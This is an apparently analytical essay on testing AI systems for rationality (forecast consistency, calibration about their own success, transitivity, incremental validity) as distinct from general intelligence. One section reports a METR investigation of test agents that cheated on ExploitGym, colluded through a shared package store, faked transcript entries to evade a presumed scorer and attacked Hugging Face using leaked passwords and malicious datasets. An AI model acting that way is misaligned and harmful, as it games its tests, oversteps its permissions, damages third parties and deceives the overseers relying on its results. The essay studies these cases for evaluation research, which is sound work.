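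Researchers found substantial contradictions in language models' forecasts, even in models that reasoned at length. Models with more consistent forecasts also made more accurate ones. This could be very useful, because a tester can check consistency before the outcomes are known. It doesn't prove that removing contradictions would make a model more accurate, since better models may do better on both. There is some evidence that training for accuracy improves consistency. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for forecasting outcomes correctly, not for consistency, and its forecasts still became more consistent.

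Rational beliefs also have to change correctly when new evidence arrives. In work that Andrews summarises, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models failed to apply Bayes' rule properly. They then trained models on the predictions of a program that did apply it, which Stanovich would call supplying missing mindware. The models improved greatly, and some of the improvement carried over to new tasks.

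Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a less familiar requirement, that a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts one expects to make later. Someone who says 40% today but expects to say 50% on average tomorrow should already say 50%. Models violated this requirement too, and further training again reduced the violations.

### Predicting their own success

A person who delegates work to an AI agent needs it to recognise which tasks it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a programming task, and separately had them attempt it. In the first experiment, which used 1,140 short tasks, every model was overconfident.

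Most models could still distinguish easier tasks from harder ones to some extent. Barkan and colleagues measured this by the chance that a model had given more confidence to a task it could do than to one it could not. Random guesses would score 0.5, and most models scored higher. A model that gives 95% confidence to every task it can do and 90% to every task it can't would get a perfect score on this measure, even though it is badly overconfident about the tasks it can't do.

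In the second experiment, a model was offered nine contracts, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. It earned $1 if it succeeded at a contract it had accepted and lost $1 if it failed, and it learned the result before seeing the next contract. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that a model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

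All the models remained overconfident, but some became more careful. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose because it took on only the tasks it was most confident about. It had hardly improved at judging which tasks it could do, but even a modest ability to judge this is enough to make being selective profitable. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing.

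Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational, given their own estimates. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80%, the expected gain from a contract is 0.80 − 0.20 = 60 cents, so accepting is rational. If the real chance is 50%, the average gain will be zero. A doctor who treats a patient after mistaking a 2% chance of disease for 95% makes the same kind of error. Because the error is in the estimates, training the model to make better decisions from them would not help much.

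However, this test of rational choice did not require much of the models. Each contract has only two possible results, so for a given amount of money already earned, expected utility theory requires little more than accepting contracts above some level of confidence. Barkan and colleagues also estimated each model's attitude to risk from the decisions being tested. They asked for an estimate and a decision together on every contract, which makes it easier for the two to agree than if they were asked for separately.

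In the third experiment, ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps. After each step, they estimated their chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though they were learning more about the problem. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and it was the weakest of the ten. Epoch AI considers the benchmark flawed, and if some of its tests reject correct solutions, the models were less overconfident than they seemed.

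### Effects of extra reasoning

Reasoning at length seems to help with some kinds of rationality and not others. Andrews reports that in the tests by Tak and colleagues, models that used more reasoning satisfied the axioms considerably more often. Zhou and colleagues had mixed results. On their cognitive science measures, OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.77 and GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, averaged 0.68. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.75 and DeepSeek-V3, which answers more directly, scored 0.79. Zhou and colleagues suspect that reasoning models sometimes overthink, though the 0.04 gap between the DeepSeek models could also come from one or two of the shorter tests.

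Barkan and colleagues expected reasoning models to judge their chances of success on the long software tasks better than other models, but the reasoning models did no better and sometimes did worse. The pattern makes sense if reasoning mainly helps with problems a model can work out from the question itself. A model can discover by calculation that two of its preferences conflict, but it can't calculate how often it fails at a certain kind of programming, because that depends on its own record. The studies differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation.

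It also limits what the portfolio study can show. Buchanan and Foster tested models that answered immediately, and they leave open whether the models would show the same preferences after deliberating. Their scores are at best a starting point for evaluating an assistant that reasons through every decision.

### Knowing a rule and following it

A model can state the right principle, do the right calculation and then choose the wrong option. Leyton-Brown asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare a job that pays $96,480 with one that pays $88,973 plus a 95.24% chance of a $7,047 bonus. The model correctly calculated that the second job was worth $95,684.56 on average, but recommended it on the grounds that its expected utility was higher. Even with the bonus, the second job pays only $96,020, so it is worse whatever happens. Leyton-Brown says the model consistently struggled with questions about jobs.

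GPT-3.5 Turbo made a similar mistake with its own preferences. In one question, it traded a baseball cap for sunglasses because it preferred sunglasses. In the next, it had sunglasses and its cousin offered a cap in exchange. The model repeated that it preferred sunglasses but agreed to the trade.

These examples show that the gap existed in older models, but not how common it was. To measure how common it was, a researcher would have to give many models of similar general ability two sets of questions. One set would ask about a principle, such as ignoring sunk costs. The other would present decisions that depend on the principle without mentioning it. If models that know a principle also tend to apply it, those that do better on the first set should also do better on the second.

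The closest result comes from Zhou and colleagues, who describe a strong correlation between theoretical and practical rationality across their models, although GPT-3.5 scored high on the first and low on the second. But their models range from 6-billion-parameter systems to GPT-4o, and a model with more general ability would probably do better on both halves of the benchmark. The theoretical half also consists mostly of reasoning puzzles and self-descriptions, not questions about how one ought to choose. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model which knows the rules will follow them.

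Several of these studies tested GPT-4o, and its results were so uneven that no single score would have predicted the others. It solved every problem in the Cognitive Reflection Test but got only a third of the marks for choosing cards to test an abstract rule. Its portfolio choices were perfectly transitive, yet it scored only 0.301 when a clearly worse third option appeared. It was also overconfident about its programming.

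### Rationality and general capability

Larger models score higher on both broad benchmarks. Raman and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on size, and Zhou and colleagues found that overall rationality correlated strongly with size but had no clear relation to the amount of training data. Much of each benchmark consists of questions with right answers, like those on ordinary capability tests.

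The relation is less clear for consistency. Buchanan and Foster included a weaker and a stronger model from each of five families. Their scores for transitivity and for ignoring a worse third option were:

| Weaker and stronger model | Transitivity | Ignoring the third option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.994 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 0.763 |
| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 0.957 and 0.983 | 0.644 and 0.322 |
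| Gemma 2 (9B) and Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.986 and 0.968 | 0.327 and 0.122 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.586 and 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857 and 1.000 | 0.498 and 0.503 |

The stronger model's choices were mostly at least as transitive as the weaker model's. On the test with an irrelevant third option, the stronger model did clearly worse in four families and about the same in the fifth. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, but they are evidence against assuming that a more capable model will be less sensitive to irrelevant options.

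Self-knowledge doesn't reliably improve with capability either. Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident on the short programming tasks and better at telling which ones they could do, but found no such trend among the GPT or Llama models. In the contract experiment, Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Claude Sonnet model.

None of these three studies tested the strongest current systems, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The newest proprietary model in the portfolio study was Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had to answer without reasoning. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the newest Zhou and colleagues tested were o1 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 would probably do well on questions with known answers, but their general capability is little evidence of whether they would ignore a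 worse third option or know when to turn down a contract.

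## The argument for preferring rationality, tested

The case for evaluating rationality ahead of intelligence has four premises:

1. An evaluation should measure whatever decides how well a system acts for its users.
2. General intelligence scores leave much of that out.
3. Standards of rationality need no norm group (the people with whom an IQ test compares each person) and no single hidden cause.
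4. Testers can apply those standards to machines.

Several writers make parts of this argument, but none makes all of it. Raman and colleagues come closest. They say that anyone deciding whether to trust a language model as an agent needs to assess its economic rationality, and that testers can do this with questions that have right answers. Zhou and colleagues also recommend rationality tests, both to developers looking for weaknesses and to users worried about a model's decisions. The claim that intelligence tests leave out good thinking comes from Stanovich and West, who were writing about people. Dhar and colleagues make a similar complaint about intelligence benchmarks for AI. Stanovich argues that rationality needs no hidden cause, and Andrews argues that testers can check consistency without an answer key.

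Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Intelligence scores may leave out much of what users need, but the missing part could be specialised knowledge, honesty or the right goals rather than rationality. Dhar and colleagues, for example, conclude that evaluators should measure generality.

### What users need

Suppose an assistant manages a household's bills. It has to read the bills correctly, estimate next month's costs, choose a payment plan that fits those estimates, and pursue what the household wants rather than, say, a bank's commission. If each of these goes right 90% of the time, independently, all four go right in only about 66% of months. A tester who measured just one of them would overestimate how well the assistant serves the household. Rationality covers the estimates and the choice of plan, but not the reading or the goal.

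Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish rational behaviour from rational thinking, and users mostly care about the behaviour. An assistant that always pays a household's most expensive debt first may behave rationally without any elaborate reasoning. The household has no reason to mind this until its circumstances change and the rule stops working.

A system that acts well for its users can be dangerous if those users are criminals. To find out how much harm they could do with it, a regulator has to measure what the system can do, even if it chooses badly when left alone. The first premise therefore suits a hospital or a household better than a regulator.

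### What general scores leave out

There is good evidence that intelligence tests for people miss particular skills, such as avoiding overconfidence. The evidence that they miss rationality as a whole is weaker, as Ritchie's review of the CART showed. In AI, a general score usually summarizes many benchmarks, and some of these already involve decisions, such as which file to edit or which button to press, so the score may leave out less than an IQ test does.

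Dhar and colleagues offer evidence that intelligence tests leave out a good deal. They compared scores on the ARC puzzles with users' preferences and with performance on practical tasks, such as answering questions and extracting names and other details from text. Doing well on ARC did not reliably mean doing well on the practical tasks. But Chollet designed ARC to require very little knowledge, and practical tasks often require a lot. The result shows that one kind of puzzle is a poor guide to usefulness, but it is much weaker evidence about an index built from dozens of benchmarks.

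The evidence on specific weaknesses is better. In the portfolio study by Buchanan and Foster, the more capable model in a family was usually more affected by an irrelevant third option. Capable models also remained overconfident about their own programming. A general score would not have revealed either weakness. Nobody has yet measured how much they harm users.

### Standards without a norm group

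A tester doesn't need to compare a forecaster with anyone else to see that a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain are inconsistent. This is an advantage over IQ, but not over ordinary AI benchmarks. A model that solves 80 out of 100 mathematics problems has solved 80% of them, regardless of how other models did. An evaluator who treats a capability score as an index also doesn't need to assume that it has a hidden cause.

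Doing without a common cause also has a drawback, because a good score on some tasks then gives less reason to expect success on others. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) accepts this limit. It proposes judging rational action by performance, which an outsider can measure without knowing how the system works, but only to compare systems that do the same class of tasks. For example, if one chess player wins more games than another, that is evidence that they play better chess but not that they would manage a pension better.

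The standards also give no answer in some situations. Raman and colleagues point out that the best move in a game can depend on what the other players will do, and that no method of combining a group's preferences has every property people want. They asked only questions with a correct answer, so they left out many topics. For a company that wants an AI negotiator, those topics may include the hardest part of the job.

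### Testing machines

Researchers have already applied these standards to language models, so the fourth premise is true at least in part. The main difficulties are that models may have learned the answers and that their choices can change with the wording or the order of the options.

It is also hard to find out what a model believes. Andrews describes work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that these did not fully explain the models' choices. A model might give a 30% chance of rain but plan a wedding as though the chance were 70%, so that the couple pays for a marquee they probably don't need. If its stated probabilities were coherent, a tester who only asked for them would give it full marks.

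Echenique and Saito's test avoids this problem by inferring beliefs from choices, but Andrews says nobody appears to have run it on language models. Testers can therefore check a model's statements and its choices separately, but have much less experience checking whether the two are consistent.

### Rational pursuit of bad goals

None of the four premises concerns whether a system's goals are good. If those goals are bad, making the system more rational can make it more harmful. Suppose an AI agent running a fraud has a list of 1,000 people, of whom 20 would fall for it, and has time to email only 100. If it chooses at random, it will find about two victims. If it can estimate who would fall for the fraud well enough to include half of the 20 among its 100, it will find ten and do five times as much harm, even though its emails are no more persuasive.

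Defenders of rationality tests can reply that intelligence has the same problem. This is true, but it gives no reason to prefer rationality.

A better reply is that consistency makes goals easier to study. If a model's choices pass Afriat's test, a tester can work out which utility functions would explain them and judge whether any of these is acceptable. No utility function can explain choices that contradict each other. Andrews suggests using his tests as a first step towards this analysis. He reports that Yamin and colleagues have estimated models' utility functions and studied how to steer models towards goals that users specify.

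However, the method only reveals preferences among the options the tester offers. A model that divides a grocery budget sensibly may still be willing to deceive someone. It is also unclear how consistent models' values are. Andrews notes that Mazeika and colleagues found more coherent values in larger models, but that later tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial incoherence. It is risky to train a model to be more consistent before finding out what it aims at.

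### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the attack. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down at the time.

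The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

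Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they got the flag in an unintended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have cheated successfully right away. Instead they searched for information about the scorer. They found Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, uploaded malicious datasets and eventually ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

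The agents carried out a complicated attack and learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, so low intelligence doesn't explain their behavior. ExploitGym was itself a capability test, and such a test could have shown how much damage the agents were able to do, but not that they would attack a company without being asked.

Poor rationality explains some of the agents' behavior, but they often weighed risks sensibly, given their goals. One considered tampering with the scoring process but dropped the idea after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its own task in more than 20%. Another agreed to an experiment that would end its own run early but help the others, reasoning that its chances were already poor: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

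Their beliefs were less impressive. Agents confidently predicted when their computers would restart, with little evidence, and were wrong. Many joined the attack with no clear idea of how it would help. Their main mistake was a false belief about the scorer, though it may have been reasonable. They had been told in their instructions that other methods would fail, and an agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it could not find out whether it had passed.

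Correcting this mistaken belief would probably have prevented the attack. An AI classified 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as expressing an interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, though METR had no time to check the classification closely. But if the agents had known that nobody would read their transcripts, they could have cheated quietly instead of attacking, by submitting the flags they had calculated.

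Wrong aims are therefore the best explanation. The agents tried to pass the test in ways their instructions ruled out, and they tried to help each other do the same. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for data access because it considered this manipulative. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so.

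This explanation is uncertain because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and what an agent writes may not reveal why it acts. METR also relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and says that those agents made mistakes.

Cheating defeated OpenAI's purpose, which was to measure hacking skill, so one could call the attack irrational by judging the agents against OpenAI's goals instead of their own. But a rationality test would then have to check whether a system shares its user's goals. The axioms of choice can't do that, because an agent that cheats whenever its task is impossible is still consistent.

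A more useful test would give agents an impossible task, an opportunity to cheat, and an easy way to tell a person about the problem, then record what they do. Researchers call this testing a propensity, or a tendency to behave in a certain way. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators can't answer either question from an intelligence score or a rationality score.

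### Describing any behaviour as rational

Another objection is that a tester can make any behaviour look rational by redescribing the options. Suppose a system compares loans two at a time and chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. This seems to violate transitivity. But the tester could count six options instead of three, treating "A when B was the alternative" as different from "A when C was the alternative". No option then appears in more than one choice, so the choices can't form a cycle. If testers can always redescribe the options this way, no system can fail the test.

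Testers can reply by deciding beforehand what counts as the same option, as Andrews's procedure largely does. Some redescriptions are reasonable, though. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who will take an apple from a basket of two but won't take the last one. The guest is being polite, and the choices are consistent because taking the last apple is a different act. A tester can judge whether a redescription is reasonable by asking whether the difference matters to the person the system is acting for. A borrower repays loan A on the same terms whichever loan the system turned down, so the tester should treat loan A as one option throughout.

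### Values in the word "rational"

That decision depends on a view about what should matter to people, so the test isn't free of values. Andrews describes coherence as value-neutral in important respects, and he is right that the axioms don't specify what anyone should want. But a tester has to choose the axioms and write the marking scheme. Raman and colleagues' default scheme penalises caution about risk, which a pensioner might want in a financial adviser.

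Users can change that scheme, and can even reward human biases, which makes sense for a researcher who wants a model to stand in for people in an experiment. This lets them choose the values, but a published ranking still has to use one scheme for everyone, and readers will take "irrational" as a criticism.

Summarising test results with a single approving word, such as "intelligent" or "rational", can be dangerous. Officials once used intelligence test scores to justify sterilisation, and people could misuse a rationality quotient in the same way. Evaluators can reduce the risk by reporting what a system did, for example that it chose a guaranteed $45 over an even chance of $100, and letting readers decide whether they approve.

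### What intelligence scores do well

The best argument for a general intelligence score is that it helps predict how a system will do on tasks nobody has tried yet. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, scores on adapted psychological tests correlated closely with scores on standard benchmarks, and Epoch AI's index rises with the length of the tasks models can complete. There is much less evidence of this kind for rationality scores. The best example is limited to forecasting, where models that make more consistent forecasts also make more accurate ones.

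A general score also benefits from drawing on many benchmarks. Kearns argues that even if each mathematics benchmark has faults, many of them together should give a better estimate of mathematical ability. If nine benchmarks have unrelated errors of the same size, the error in their average is a third as large. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the benchmarks share, such as inflated scores from a model that saw the questions from all nine during training. Researchers have fewer tests of each rational skill to average.

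General scores are also better for tracking progress. Epoch AI's index can place models released years apart on one scale. But nearly all the models in the portfolio study were already close to perfect on transitivity, so that measure can't show much more improvement. A government trying to predict when AI systems could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face without help would learn more from the trend in capability.

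But a prediction that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about a particular skill. Kearns also warns that capability estimates often reflect little more than a model's size. Users who already know that one model is much larger than another may therefore learn less from the general score than it seems.

### One score, two scores or a profile

Evaluators could report a single target, report both intelligence and rationality, or give a profile of separate abilities. Imagine three assistants with these scores out of 100:

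| Assistant | Capability | Consistency of choices | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 60 |

An evaluator who reports only capability will rank A first. If the evaluator also reports rationality, as the average of the last two columns, A scores 55 and B and C score 70 each. This reveals A's weakness but makes B and C look identical. The full profile shows that B is better for someone who needs to know how far to trust its estimates, and C is better for someone who wants similar cases treated alike.

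A single score is enough for tracking progress or deciding which models need closer inspection. Reporting both rationality and intelligence scores is closest to what Stanovich and West propose for people, since they want rationality tests as well as IQ tests. Two scores are better than one, but they still don't show the difference between B and C.

A profile has disadvantages too. It takes more testing, and each part is less precise than a total score. If a profile has 20 independent parts, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a weakness, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Developers can also advertise whichever part looks best. Evaluators can limit this by choosing the parts in advance and publishing every model's results on all of them.

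How much of this is necessary depends on the system. Hernández-Orallo recommends testing specialised systems on their tasks and general systems on their abilities. For a general assistant, a profile is the most useful of the three options, provided it includes the capability score. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to report propensities alongside that score rather than average them into it, so that high capability can't cancel out a tendency to cheat.

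### A test of incremental validity

Adding a rationality score to a profile is worthwhile only if users can learn something from it that they can't learn from the capability score. They may not be able to, because larger models do better on the rationality benchmarks of both Raman and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. Calling rationality a formative construct doesn't resolve this question, and nobody seems to have published a study that resolves it.

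Such a study needs an outcome that matters to users and isn't another test. For AI programmers, it could be the share of their work that clients accept without having to redo it. Researchers would collect this for many models, along with scores for capability and for one rational skill, such as calibration. They would then fit the equation

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × capability + b₂ × log(size) + b₃ × calibration + error

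where the b's are numbers chosen to make the predictions as accurate as possible. They would fit it once without calibration and once with it, then compare how well the two versions predict results for models left out of the fitting. If calibration improves the predictions, it has incremental validity. Researchers should repeat this for each skill, because calibration might help while transitivity doesn't.

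The equation includes model size because of Kearns's warning. If size were left out, calibration might appear useful only because it is another sign of how large a model is. Developers often keep the size of their best models secret, so researchers would have to start with open models. They would also need several measures of capability, because error in a single measure could make calibration look more useful than it is.

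The study would have to include many models. Suppose capability and size explain 36% of the variance in the outcome, and adding calibration raises this to 41%. Researchers would need about 90 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If calibration raised it only to 38%, they would need about 250. Raman and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Buchanan and Foster each tested 20 models or fewer. Models from the same family also resemble each other, so 90 models provide less information than 90 unrelated cases would.

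An experiment could answer the question with fewer models. Researchers would make two copies of each of several open models, train one copy to be better calibrated, and give the other the same amount of unrelated training. They would check that the copies still had the same general capability, then give both the same jobs for real clients. If clients had to redo less of the better-calibrated copies' work, that would be evidence that calibration itself improves the work in a way that a capability score alone would not show.
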